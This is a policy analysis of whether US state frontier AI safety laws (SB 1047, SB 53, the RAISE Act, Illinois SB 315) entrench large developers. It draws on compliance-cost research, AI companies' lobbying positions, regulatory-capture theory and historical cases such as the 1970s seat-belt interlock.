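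A company's support for a mild law is a poor guide to whether it will oppose a stronger one. IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic backed the RAISE Act as signed. They may have hoped regulation would go no further, but six months later Anthropic proposed mandatory outside testing.

So far New York has weakened its law to roughly match California's, while Illinois has passed a stricter one. Illinois acted after Mythos had alarmed officials, so that model may have influenced its audit requirement more than the earlier state laws did. If Illinois drops the requirement before it takes effect, to match the other two states, that will be a second good example for the ceiling view. If California or New York adopts the requirement, that would be good evidence that a mild first law can leave room for a stronger one.

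## Do safety rules cost small developers more than large ones?

The fear that safety rules entrench the largest AI companies rests on the claim that small developers must spend a larger share of their budgets on compliance than large ones. No one has tested this claim on the frontier AI laws because they are too new. Economists have tested it on other kinds of regulation, with mixed results, and a few rough estimates exist for AI.

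### American firms of every size

Trebbi, Zhang and Simkovic (2023), in *The Cost of Regulatory Compliance in the United States*, estimated how much of its wage bill each American firm spends on following rules. They identified the regulatory tasks in a database of 19,636 work tasks, then combined the results with a government survey of what about 1.2 million workplaces spent on each occupation from 2002 to 2014. On their strictest definition of a regulatory task, the average firm spent 1.34% of its wage bill on compliance.

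The smallest firms spent the lowest share of their wages on compliance. The share rose with firm size up to about 500 employees, then fell. Firms with about 500 employees spent a share 47% greater than the smallest firms and 18% greater than the largest. For example, if the largest firms spent 1.3% of their wages on compliance, those with 500 employees would spend about 1.5% and the smallest about 1%.

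This hump seems to have two causes. Legislators exempt small firms from many rules, and firms lose those exemptions as they grow. Large firms can also afford specialists who do compliance work more efficiently. Specialists' share of compliance spending almost triples between firms with 50 employees and firms with 5,000. Trebbi and colleagues found no sign that lighter enforcement explains small firms' low costs.

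Fixed compliance costs do not weigh most heavily on the smallest companies in the American economy as a whole, largely because legislators have given small companies exemptions. The greater concern is companies that have outgrown those exemptions but are still too small to comply cheaply, though even their disadvantage is modest. But the study covers only existing firms, so it omits those that regulation stopped from starting. It also leaves out the one-off cost of learning the rules and the fees of outside lawyers, which probably matter more to a start-up than to a bank.

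### What happened after Europe's privacy law

The European Union began enforcing its General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which restricts what companies can do with personal data, in May 2018. In *Privacy & market concentration*, Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2022) tracked which outside technology companies more than 27,000 popular websites used that year, for instance to sell advertising or count visitors. Within a week after enforcement began, the websites had cut their use of these vendors by 15%. They were more likely to drop small vendors than big ones, so the vendor market became 17% more concentrated, and Google and Facebook gained share.

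Most of this had reversed by the end of 2018, when both the number of vendors that websites used and the overall concentration were back to their earlier levels. The exception was advertising, which regulators had scrutinised most closely and which was still 6.3% more concentrated than before the law. Entrenchment means a lasting advantage, so only the advertising result might show it, and the data stop after seven months.

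The recovery is hard to interpret because regulators did not fine anyone in this industry until the end of 2020. Websites may have gone back to their old vendors when they noticed that nobody was being punished, in which case the effect would have lasted longer under strict enforcement. Websites' use of vendors had also been growing for years, and Johnson and colleagues had no clean group of unaffected websites for comparison, so they are more confident in their results for the first week than for the rest of the year.

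Small vendors lost business because their own customers dropped them, not because regulators drove them out, and this is also relevant to AI. Websites worried about their legal position may have felt safer with a well-known supplier.

The effect on phone apps looks much larger. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's app store from 2016 to 2019. About a third of the available apps disappeared when the law took effect, and the rate of new releases fell by 47%. The number of new apps that reached 10,000 installations fell nearly as much, so at least some of the missing apps would have attracted users. In a survey of 650 German developers, one in seven said they had removed an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven said they had decided not to launch an app they had already developed.

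New apps also became rarer in Apple's store, so a change in Google's policies is unlikely to explain the fall in entry. But the law applied to almost every app with European users, which left few unaffected apps for comparison. The main results count apps and do not compare small developers with large ones. They are evidence that a privacy law can keep products off the market, which is only part of the entrenchment claim.

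Apps are also an imperfect comparison for frontier models because many earn so little that a few weeks of extra work can make them unprofitable. The GDPR reduced what developers could earn by restricting the data that makes advertising valuable, and 38% of the surveyed developers who relied on advertising reported lower revenue. A duty to publish a safety framework does not take away a comparable source of income.

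### Drugs and medical devices

The strongest evidence that safety regulation can help large companies comes from the drug industry. Thomas (1990), in *Regulation and Firm Size*, studied how US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) rules affected companies with different research budgets, using trends in British productivity to estimate what would have happened without those rules. Smaller American companies suffered "devastating" losses in research productivity. The largest lost a little, but reduced competition raised their sales by more than enough to compensate. This is what the theory of raising rivals' costs predicts. The finding depends on Britain being a fair comparison, and anything else that changed research in only one of the two countries would distort it.

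Later work on medical devices points the same way. *Regulating the Innovators* (Rogers 2023) found that when the FDA relaxed its rules for some types of device and not others, innovation increased in the deregulated types. The increase was particularly strong among small and inexperienced firms.

Approval systems can also favour large companies by deciding on their applications faster. *Why Do Bigger Firms Receive Faster Drug Approvals?* examined 766 new drugs submitted to the FDA between 1979 and 2000. Large firms waited less for two main reasons. Officials knew them from previous applications, a history that newcomers lack, and the agency moved faster on the first drugs for a disease, which patients were pressing for. Both can happen even if companies have not captured the agency.

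The American frontier laws do not require such approval, so the drug evidence is mainly relevant to proposals for licensing models or testing them before release.

### What the frontier duties cost

Nobody seems to have published a measurement of what California's SB 53 or New York's RAISE Act costs a developer. The most detailed estimate for comparable duties is in *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) by The Future Society, a think tank that favoured strict rules. It estimates the cost of complying with the most demanding draft then under negotiation in Europe, assuming each model would need five extra staff for at least three months at San Francisco salaries, two rounds of outside evaluation, technical documentation and a quality management system. The table adds up these costs and compares them with the investment needed to build a model of each size.

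| Computing operations used in training | Investment in the model | Compliance cost | Share of investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | €61 million | €0.8 million | 1.34% |
| 10^25 | €234 million | €1.0 million | 0.42% |
| About 2 × 10^25 (OpenAI's GPT-4) | €457 million | €1.0 million | 0.22% |
| 10^26 | €1,993 million | €1.4 million | 0.07% |

The largest model takes 33 times as much investment as the smallest, but less than twice as much compliance spending. Critics of regulation are therefore right that compliance costs the smaller developer more in proportion to its investment, about 19 times as much. But an investor willing to risk €61 million on a new model is unlikely to withdraw over another €0.8 million.

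These figures are probably too low. They compare compliance costs with a total that includes the full price of the chips, which a company can reuse for its next model or rent instead of buying. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) gives an estimate of $41 million for GPT-4's training run alone, and compliance would cost 2% to 3% of that. The Future Society also assumed that developers already had teams searching for dangerous behaviour, and counted only the extra work. That is reasonable for OpenAI, but a newcomer might have to build such a team from nothing.

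AEI's *How Much Might AI Legislation Cost in the US?* calls official forecasts of compliance costs "notoriously unreliable". It describes an experiment in which chatbots, told to act as compliance officers, produced much higher estimates for two American rules, though these are also guesses. Even if the European estimate is ten times too low, a developer investing €234 million would spend about €10 million on compliance, or 4% of its investment. That would be an irritation, and could matter to a company already short of money, but it would rarely decide whether a developer enters the market.

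The duties that Europe finally adopted also differ from the draft. Developers can follow a code of practice that covers model evaluation, safety and security measures, internal governance, and the tracking and reporting of incidents, according to a guide by METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models. Protecting a model from theft could easily cost more than documenting it. Companies that decline to sign the code, as Meta did, must show that they comply in another way.

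Europe has no revenue threshold for these duties. They apply to every company that trains a model with more than 10^25 operations and deploys it in the EU, although the European AI Office can exempt a model above that level or include one below it. By default, then, a small company with one very large model has much the same obligations as Google. If frontier rules are shutting out small developers, the effect should appear in Europe before California.

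### Rules on how companies use AI

The European AI Act's rules for high-risk uses, such as software that ranks job applicants, reach far more small companies. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027*, reports that the European Commission estimates the extra cost at €23,850 to €40,400 per system, for systems already covered by product-safety and quality-management rules. Such figures probably come from the Commission's *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (2021), although the exact range may come from a later calculation. DataGuidance, a legal research service, reports the study's average cost as about €30,000 a year for each AI product, or roughly 17% of the investment in it.

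The 17% figure caused an argument almost immediately. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank critical of the AI Act, predicted that the law would cost Europe more than €30 billion by 2025. CEPS, the research organisation that had led the Commission's study, objected in *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021) that the 17% applied only to high-risk systems, which it expected to be about a tenth of the total, and only to companies that did not already meet any of the requirements.

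The more important disagreement was over quality management systems, the documented procedures a company uses to design, check and correct its products. CEPS estimated that a company without one would pay €193,000 to €330,000 to set it up, then €71,400 a year to maintain it. The Commission left this cost out of its assessment. According to ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021), Commission staff said most companies making AI systems already had such procedures, and including the cost would be "misleading".

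The Commission's reasoning holds for an established maker of heart monitors but not for a ten-person start-up. On these figures, the established company would pay about €30,000 a year to comply for a new AI product. The start-up would pay at least €193,000 before it sold anything, then about €100,000 a year. The cost falls mainly on newcomers, which an average per system does not show.

Some critics give higher estimates. The Parliament Magazine's *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators*, an article arguing for postponing the act, put the initial cost for a company with 50 workers at €320,000 to €600,000. But it also said that such companies already work under some of the world's strictest product-safety rules. If so, many probably already have quality systems and would avoid much of that cost.

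Companies may not be able to separate the AI Act's costs from those of other laws. *Simplifying European AI Regulation* (2025), which drew on interviews with companies, concluded that they struggled most with overlaps between the act and existing rules on medical devices, machinery and finance, rather than with the act itself. Smaller companies often could not tell which rules applied to them.

The EU has since postponed the high-risk duties for standalone systems to December 2027. The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025) describes a plan to extend some of the relief for small companies to somewhat larger ones. This extension makes sense if Europe resembles the United States, where firms with about 500 employees carry the heaviest burden.

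Ball also warns that relying too heavily on rules about how AI is used would spread the burden to firms throughout the economy. Rules on frontier developers fall on a handful of companies that already spend enormous sums. Someone mainly concerned about competition should therefore prefer rules on frontier developers to rules on uses, other things being equal.

### What the $500 million line changes

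California, New York and Illinois reserve most of their duties for frontier developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. Suppose the full duties cost $8 million a year, enough for 20 staff at $400,000 each, and the basic duties that also apply to smaller developers cost $50,000. A developer with $100 million in revenue would then spend 0.05% of it on compliance, and one with $10 billion would spend 0.08%. Compliance usually takes a larger share of a smaller company's revenue, and it would here too if the full duties applied to everyone, because the smaller developer would then spend 8%.

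A company that had just crossed the $500 million threshold would bear the heaviest burden, 1.6% of revenue. Trebbi and colleagues found a similar but less steep hump. They also note that in Europe, where many rules start at a particular size, too many firms seem to be below the most efficient size and too few in the middle. A frontier developer might likewise try to stay under the threshold.

A company near the revenue threshold probably would not try to stay below it for long. If it kept 40 cents of each extra dollar it earned, another $20 million in sales would cover the $8 million cost of the duties. If its revenue were doubling every year, it would add that much in about three weeks. A bakery can stay under a staffing threshold by not hiring one more worker, but a developer that needs billions for its next model can hardly turn customers away. The developer would also have some warning,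 because JD Supra's *California SB 53* explains that the state's test uses revenue from the previous calendar year.

The same test counts the revenue of a developer's affiliates, so a large company cannot escape the duties by putting its frontier model in a small subsidiary. The computing threshold may be easier to avoid. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) recommends that regulators count all the computing power a developer uses to make a model, because a narrower definition would let companies leave essential work out of the count.

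A company that releases an open-weight model, which anyone can download, may earn so little from it that the company falls below the revenue threshold and avoids most of the duties, even if millions of people use the model. This is good for competition but leaves a gap in safety, because the risk of catastrophe does not depend on the developer's income. Europe's rules leave a smaller gap, but they require developers to track incidents involving copies they cannot see.

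Firms that build products on someone else's model have no duties under these laws unless they also train a frontier model. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* points out that California's and New York's laws bind only model developers, whereas the vetoed SB 1047 also covered computing providers and auditors. Start-ups could still pay indirectly if their suppliers raised prices. But a developer with $1 billion in revenue would need to raise its prices by only 0.8% to pass on the whole $8 million, and prices in this market have been falling fast.

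Start-ups have a better argument when they say that large customers pass legal duties down to them. A bank that must document its use of AI may demand the same documents from every supplier, including those the law exempts. Mills reports that European companies increasingly put AI compliance warranties into their contracts and look for documented governance when choosing suppliers. The websites that dropped small vendors in 2018 show how quickly customers can act on compliance worries, and a statutory exemption would not have stopped them.

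This may apply only weakly to the American frontier laws. In Europe, a business that uses a high-risk system has its own legal duties, which give it a reason to question its suppliers. A bank in California has no duty under SB 53, whoever supplies its model. It might copy the law's requirements into its contracts out of caution, but nobody seems to have measured how often that happens. A survey of start-ups' contracts before and after the laws took effect would help to answer that question.

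### Whether computing power is the bigger barrier

The cost of computing power keeps out far more companies than the cost of complying with the rules now in force. In late 2023, The Future Society counted only six companies that had trained a model with more than 10^24 operations, and only one or two that had exceeded 10^25. None of these rules applied yet, so safety regulation does not explain the low numbers. Training has since become more expensive. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* quotes a forecast of about $1 billion for a frontier model in 2024 and about $10 billion for the next generation. A compliance cost of $10 million would add 1% to the first figure and 0.1% to the second.

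This comparison works only for rules whose main cost is staff time. A rule that delayed a release could cost much more. Suppose a company borrowed €2 billion at 10% a year to build a model, then had to wait three months for approval. The interest alone for those months would be €50 million, about 35 times the compliance cost estimated for a model of that size. The company could use its chips for other work while it waited, but the finished model would be becoming outdated.

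Large developers could bear such a delay more easily because they would have other models on sale. If AI regulators behaved like the FDA, they would also decide faster for companies they already knew. Anthropic's proposal for compulsory outside testing comes closer to an FDA-style system than any American law in force. How much it favoured the leading companies would depend on how long the tests took and whether newcomers had to wait longer than established developers.

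## How AI companies' positions changed from California's vetoed bill to later state laws

If early safety rules protect the leading AI companies, those companies should want them, and in May 2023 OpenAI seemed to. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, asked US senators for a federal agency that would license models above some level of ability and could revoke the licences of companies that broke the rules. He also proposed outside audits, but said new laws should not hold back small companies or open-source projects.

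A company risks very little by asking for a rule in general terms. California's SB 1047 was the first serious chance to see how OpenAI and its rivals would respond when an American legislature was about to pass one.

### The bill that most large developers opposed

State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. It covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million of computing power to train, a threshold no public model had yet reached. Before training such a model, a developer would have had to protect it against theft, make sure it could be shut down, and write a safety protocol. Before releasing the model, the developer would have had to assess whether it could cause mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage, for example through a biological weapon or a cyberattack. The bill would have prohibited the release of any model that posed an unreasonable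 risk of such harm.

In June 2024 the bill was fairly close to what Altman had asked for. According to an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024), a new state body, the Frontier Model Division, would have accredited private auditors. From 2028, a developer would have needed a certificate from one of these auditors before releasing a covered model. The committee denied that this was a licensing regime, and no official would have approved individual models, but the certificate, like a licence, would have been required for release.

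The trade associations opposed the bill. One of them, the Chamber of Progress, argued that it would entrench the largest developers because it treated adaptations of their existing models more leniently than a newcomer's new model. The Chamber's partners include Google, Apple and Amazon, according to the blog anintent. The Chamber may have been right about the effect, but companies don't usually pay lobbyists to oppose rules that would give them an advantage. The June version of the bill also had a clause that would have helped newcomers by requiring developers to publish uniform prices for access to covered models.

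Google and Meta also objected in their own names. Google warned that California would become one of the world's "least favorable jurisdictions" for AI, and more than 130 start-up founders signed a letter against the bill with Y Combinator, which invests in start-ups, according to LAist. Few of those founders would ever have trained a model costing $100 million. But opponents argued that fear of liability would stop companies from releasing open models, according to CalMatters (2024), and many start-ups build their products on models that Meta gives away. Supporters included former OpenAI employees and Elon Musk, whose company xAI trains frontier models.

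Anthropic said it would support the bill if legislators amended it. Its requests included abolishing the proposed Frontier Model Division, limiting penalties to violations that caused harm or an imminent risk, and dropping a requirement that cloud computing providers check their customers (Center for AI Safety, *AI Safety Newsletter #40*). In August, legislators replaced the division with a smaller board. They also exempted researchers who spent less than $10 million adapting an open model (TechRepublic, *Controversial California AI Law Moves Forward with Amendments from Anthropic*), but kept the requirement for cloud providers. On August 21, Anthropic (2024) told Governor Newsom that the bill was now about halfway between the original version and Anthropic's proposal. It said the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", but that it was not certain.

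Anthropic asked legislators to abolish the regulator, which a company hoping to capture it would hardly do. Its requests fit a more ordinary kind of self-interest, since they would have reduced the penalties and supervision that Anthropic and its rivals would face.

OpenAI (2024) wrote to Wiener on the same day to oppose the bill. It argued that national security was a federal matter, that a patchwork of state laws would slow innovation, and that engineers might leave California. Wiener replied that the company had not criticised any of the bill's provisions, according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). OpenAI could say that it had been consistent, because Altman had asked for a federal agency. But the three federal bills that the letter endorsed would have supported a government AI safety institute, given researchers access to computing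 power, and funded AI education, without requiring anyone to get a licence.

As Leicht observes, the August amendments won over few opponents. Members of Congress including Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, had asked Newsom to veto the bill. A follow-up letter from House Science Committee Democrats (2024) acknowledged the improvements but still found "substantial problems". The California Chamber of Commerce's *Floor Alert* (2024) told legislators that no amount of fine-tuning could fix the bill.

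Some critics had a better argument than the trade groups. In *The Timing of AI Regulation*, an issue of his newsletter Hyperdimensional, Dean Ball called the bill premature. He thought waiting would be dangerous only if models jumped from harmless to catastrophic over 6 to 18 months, nobody controlled those models, and governments did nothing during that time. He thought it very unlikely that all three would occur, partly because a federal government that feels threatened "tends to lash out aggressively". The sudden ban on Mythos two years later proved him right about the government's reaction, but it also shows that legislators who wait are relying on this kind of abrupt federal action.

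Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on September 29, 2024. He agreed that California should not wait for a catastrophe, but objected that the bill covered only the largest models. He said smaller models might be just as dangerous and the bill could give the public a false sense of security. The blog Astral Codex Ten, relying on anonymous supporters of the bill, dismissed this explanation and blamed investors who had lobbied Newsom. It named Ron Conway, one of Newsom's biggest donors, and Reid Hoffman. A year later, Hoffman defended Anthropic against David Sacks's accusation of regulatory capture.

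The same post argues that SB 1047 could not have been a plot by the big AI companies because OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. That is nearly right. A rule can still help one large company at the expense of the others, and Anthropic eventually supported this one. But the opposition suggests that most of the leading developers did not expect the bill to protect them as a group.

### What legislators removed from SB 53

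After the veto, Newsom commissioned the expert report on frontier AI, and Wiener based his next bill on it. The table compares the vetoed bill with two versions of its successor, using an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025).

| | SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | SB 53 before its last amendments | SB 53 as signed in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on releasing unreasonably risky models | Yes | No | No |
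| Outside audits | Yes | From 2030 | None |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of the computing cost of training, then 30% | $10 million | $1 million |
| Who bears the main duties | Developers of models costing over $100 million to train | Developers with over $100 million in revenue | Frontier developers with over $500 million in revenue |
| Who can change the definitions | A state board | The attorney general | The legislature, with official advice |

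The maximum first penalty under SB 1047 for a model trained with $1 billion of computing power would have been $100 million, a hundred times the maximum under SB 53. This comparison slightly overstates how much harsher SB 1047 was, because its penalties applied only when a model caused harm or threatened public safety. Under SB 53, the state can fine a large developer for failing to publish a document or for breaking its own safety framework.

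The committee wrote that legislators had narrowed SB 53 "to address opposition concerns". Besides the changes in the table, they removed whistleblower protection for contractors and let companies keep their assessments of the risks from internal use out of public view.

Anthropic was the first large developer to endorse SB 53. In its letter, it said that without the bill, companies might be tempted to cut back on safety and disclosure to compete. Anthropic had something to gain, because the law would stop OpenAI or Google from getting ahead by being less careful. But that would help it against other large companies. Anthropic also praised the exemptions for smaller companies, which suggests it wasn't trying to keep them out of the market.

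In August 2025, OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, asked Newsom to treat a developer as complying with California's rules if it had signed the EU's code of practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency, Transformer reports. The final law lets California accept federal rules in place of its own, but only if they are at least as strict. It has no similar provision for the EU code.

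KQED's *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes* reports that Meta, which had fought SB 1047, called the new law "a positive step" after Newsom signed it. Because Meta praised the law only after it had passed, the statement is weak evidence that the company wanted it.

The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology associations, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association, remained opposed. They objected that SB 53's $500 million threshold left out small developers, which they said could also build dangerous models, and gave the Chinese developer DeepSeek as an example. This objection is the closest thing in this record to an attempt to raise rivals' costs. In 2024, the Chamber's coalition had instead worried about what SB 1047 would do to start-ups.

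The associations' safety argument was reasonable, and Newsom's experts had made the same one. But removing the threshold would have put the full duties on companies for which compliance is relatively expensive. It might also have made the bill harder to pass, which would have suited groups that disliked it anyway. Legislators ultimately kept the threshold.

### How Illinois got an audit requirement

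New York's RAISE Act originally included an audit requirement too. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) says the requirement was dropped during months of negotiations heavily influenced by the industry. OpenAI and Anthropic both backed the milder act that Governor Hochul signed.

Illinois then passed SB 315, which includes annual audits. Dougherty (2026) reports in *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* that OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the bill in the legislature, where only five senators voted against it and the House passed it unanimously. TechNet objected that auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards, and the Chamber of Progress urged legislators to reject the bill. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) note in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* that the Trump administration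 strongly opposed state laws of this kind.

OpenAI changed at least its approach to state laws. In 2024, it argued against a state bill by warning of a patchwork of rules. Later, with no federal law in sight and two state laws already passed, avoiding a patchwork became a reason to help a third state copy them. OpenAI's representative, Caitlin Niedermeyer, told Illinois senators that federal regulation was still preferable, but that Illinois, California and New York could create a "de facto national direction" if their laws matched.

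The Illinois audit is also easier for companies to accept than the one in SB 1047. SB 1047's auditor would have checked whether developers met the bill's own requirements, including not releasing a model with unreasonable risks. In Illinois, the auditor checks whether a company follows the framework it wrote for itself. Scott Wisor of the Secure AI Project, who helped shape the bill, told Dougherty that a developer could follow its framework faithfully, satisfy the auditor and still release something dangerous. He called the law a huge step forward, but he wants outsiders to assess the models themselves.

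### Opposing a bill, weakening it and backing what is left

The table shows where five large developers stood on each bill. "Unclear" means the company's own position is uncertain, though trade associations may have lobbied on its behalf.

| Developer | SB 1047 | SB 53 | RAISE Act | SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Sought a weaker bill, then cautiously supported it | Endorsed it | Backed it as signed | Supported it |
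| OpenAI | Opposed it | Sought other ways to comply | Backed it as signed | Supported it |
| Meta | Opposed it | Praised it after signing | Unclear | Unclear |
| Google | Opposed it | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| xAI | Its founder, Elon Musk, supported it | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| *Sources* | Letters from Anthropic and OpenAI; CalMatters | California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection; Transformer; KQED | IAPP | Dougherty |

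Google opposed SB 1047, presumably because it expected the bill to hurt it more than it would gain from any harm to its competitors. Anthropic asked for a weaker bill, which meant a lighter burden on every covered developer. One would not expect either position from a company seeking a barrier against newcomers, but people on both sides of this debate tend to treat all company involvement as the same thing.

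A company's support for an already weakened bill is harder to interpret, because the company may just be accepting a bill that will pass anyway. Readers who see only the last two columns of the table might wrongly conclude that OpenAI had always wanted to be regulated.

Illinois offers the strongest case for suspecting entrenchment. An audit is a fixed cost, OpenAI and Anthropic supported the bill, and most of the opposition came from trade associations that represent a wider range of firms. But the two companies' support does not mean they asked for the audit. Developers with less than $500 million in revenue are exempt, so the only rivals it could burden are large competitors and start-ups that have already reached that revenue.

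### What policy experts said about industry influence

Public letters are a poor guide to what companies say in private, so interviews with people who see more of the process are useful. In *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues report 17 interviews with AI policy experts, held in January and February 2024. The experts included current and former congressional staff, academics, and people at think tanks and advocacy groups, mostly in the United States. None worked for a company that developed general-purpose AI.

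Most of the experts interviewed feared that industry influence would lead to weak regulation or none. Companies' use of AI policy to affect competition came up in only three interviews, and two of those experts doubted it was happening. One said that regulatory barriers to entry hardly matter when a single training run costs a billion dollars. Most of the experts also did not think the industry had already captured American AI policy.

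Wei and colleagues showed the experts a list of ways in which companies can influence policy and asked which mattered most in AI.

| Channel of influence | Interviews, out of 17 |
|---|---|
| Setting the agenda, for example by defining which risks matter | 15 |
| Advocacy, such as lobbying and private meetings | 13 |
| Influence over academic research | 10 |
| Controlling what information officials receive | 9 |
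| The status of technical experts and chief executives | 7 |
| Influence over the media | 7 |

California's experience fits the top of this list quite well. One expert worried that Anthropic's voluntary safety policy and the promises leading companies had made to the White House were setting the agenda for regulation. Eighteen months later, Senator Scott Wiener's office said in a press release, *What They Are Saying*, that SB 53 "codifies these voluntary commitments". The companies did not have to lobby for this because they had written the only detailed safety frameworks that legislators could copy.

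The experts also said that trade associations generally lobby against any regulation of general-purpose AI, and that the biggest companies may have more influence over them. If so, a company can endorse a bill or stay silent while an association it funds lobbies against it. Anthropic, which supported SB 53, is the only large developer on the official lists of supporters and opponents for SB 1047 in June 2024 and SB 53 in September 2025. The registered opponents of the two bills were associations or similar groups, apart from a few businesses with little connection to AI.

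Seventeen interviews are too few to show how common any of this is. The experts chose from a list the interviewer gave them, and they spoke before California's legislature debated SB 1047. Their judgements are still useful because they did not know which companies would later support which laws.

### Whether this was regulatory capture

In *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), the political scientist Daniel Carpenter and the historian David Moss complain that people diagnose capture far too easily, often with no evidence except that an industry liked a rule. They argue that anyone who alleges capture must define the public interest in a way that others could dispute, show that the industry intended to move policy away from it, and show that policy moved as a result.

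Whether removing audits from SB 53 served the public interest depends on how the public interest is defined. One reasonable definition comes from Newsom's expert group, whose leaders included the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, a prominent opponent of SB 1047. The group recommended independent evaluation, and the Assembly committee thought the audit clause fit that recommendation. By this standard, removing the clause moved the bill away from the public interest. But Wei and colleagues' experts named 14 different goals for AI regulation, and someone who cares most about innovation might think the bill better without audits.

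The committee said the amendments answered the opposition's concerns, which is decent evidence that industry pressure changed the policy. However, it did not say who had asked for which change. Governor Newsom had also already vetoed one bill, so Wiener had to consider what the governor would sign as well as what companies wanted.

The evidence of intent is the weakest part of the case. The trade associations plainly wanted a milder bill, but they said it would serve the public, and some of them probably believed that. Internal documents could show otherwise, as they eventually did for the tobacco industry, but no such documents are public here.

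It is plausible but unproven that companies captured SB 53 to weaken it. The claim that they captured it to shut out competitors is much weaker. The associations asked for smaller developers to bear the heavier duties, but legislators refused, so this was not capture. The associations also lost the dispute over audits in Illinois.

Carpenter and Moss also distinguish strong capture, where the public would be better off with no rule, from weak capture, where an industry has reduced a rule's benefits without eliminating them. Even if companies captured SB 53, the capture looks weak. California now has published safety frameworks, incident reports and whistleblower protection that it would not otherwise have, and the law costs small developers very little.

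### What the failed bill did to later ones

One way to read these two years is that SB 1047 required too much and created an opposition that has forced every later law to be weaker. The other is that the fight over SB 1047 made the later laws possible, because the veto led to an expert report that gave legislators and companies something to bargain over.

The official lists of opponents give some support to the first reading. At least eight of the nine organisations that registered against SB 53, or asked for changes to it, had done the same with SB 1047. But SB 1047 did not create these opponents, since most were permanent associations that lobby on all kinds of bills. There were also fewer of them than in 2024, when the list had 21 names. The supporters' list grew from about 40 names to more than 50 and became more varied, with unions, parents' groups and the University of California joining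 the AI safety organisations. SB 1047 does not fully explain these changes, because SB 53 was milder and therefore easier to support.

The expert report seems to have mattered more. According to Transformer, the report's recommendations mostly resembled the policies Newsom had just vetoed, apart from legal liability for harm. Once experts chosen by the governor had endorsed transparency rules, opponents had a harder time calling the whole idea reckless. The Chamber of Commerce had said nothing could fix SB 1047. A year later, the trade associations quoted the report at length in their letter against SB 53, so they were arguing about how well the bill followed the experts' advice.

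Anthropic also said that lessons from SB 1047 informed its decision to support SB 53. A bill that only requires companies to publish information looks moderate next to one that would have banned some releases. Within a year of the veto, the industry got a better deal in California, although some of SB 1047's supporters had warned that it had rejected the best deal it would ever get.

The same laws might have come sooner without the fight over SB 1047. After the veto, Ball suggested that supporters split the bill up and seek agreement on audits, whistleblower protection and transparency separately, which is roughly what the states have since done. If Wiener had started with a transparency bill in 2024, Newsom might have signed it then, and opponents might have had less practice at fighting AI bills. Or Newsom might have seen no need for it, with no stronger bill to compare it with and no report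 to justify it.

The outcome in Illinois suggests that SB 1047 did not leave behind an opposition strong enough to keep every later law weak. Mostly the same associations fought the audit requirement there and lost badly. By then Mythos had alarmed officials, and the two developers that would be easiest to present as victims of the law supported it. The opposition to SB 1047 had depended partly on OpenAI's involvement.

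SB 1047's ban on releasing unreasonably dangerous models has fared worse than its audit requirement. None of the three state laws includes such a ban, which would have hurt a leading developer more than any other part of SB 1047 if one of its models turned out to be dangerous.

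## What followed early safety rules for cars, chemicals, crops and carbon

California's frontier AI law has been in force for less than a year, so it is too soon to know how it will affect later laws, but older technologies have decades of history. In 1974 the US Congress banned a car safety requirement about a year after it took effect. In 1978 the US banned one use of an industrial chemical, nine years before a treaty limited the chemical worldwide. Europe stopped approving genetically modified crops in 1998 and then tightened its rules. Australia repealed a price on carbon emissions after two years.

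### Cars

New American cars had to have seat belts from 1968, but only 12% to 15% of people wore them, according to the Transportation Research Board's *Buckling Up* (2004). The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal car safety agency, therefore wanted cars to protect people automatically, mainly with airbags. Carmakers objected. In April 1971 Henry Ford II and Lee Iacocca of Ford complained to President Nixon, and the government soon postponed the airbag requirement.

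As a stopgap, NHTSA let carmakers install an *ignition interlock*, which stopped the engine from starting until everyone in the front had fastened a belt. From August 1973, every new car without automatic protection had to have one.

By some reports, belt use rose to about 60%. A belt cuts a front-seat occupant's risk of dying in a crash by about 45%, so the interlock probably saved lives. But many drivers hated it because the belts were uncomfortable and the sensors unreliable. A bag of groceries on the passenger seat could stop the car from starting. Some drivers learned to disable the device, and others complained to Congress, which received more letters about the interlock than about Nixon's dismissal of the Watergate prosecutor.

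In October 1974 Congress prohibited NHTSA from requiring seat-belt interlocks, or any warning buzzer that lasted longer than eight seconds. It also gave itself the power to veto future rules requiring airbags or other automatic protection. The short buzzer that remained did little to increase belt use, and the Transportation Research Board found no scientific basis for the eight-second limit.

Mother Jones (1977) accused the carmakers of a "double fix", in which the interlock gave officials a reason to drop airbags and carmakers then lobbied for the amendment that killed the interlock. Some anonymous congressional staff told the magazine that Ford had written the amendment, but the drivers' letters are enough to explain the vote. Still, the interlock did help carmakers put off airbags. The case therefore gives some support to the displacement view as well as the backlash view, because a measure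 that Ford preferred had replaced one it wanted to avoid.

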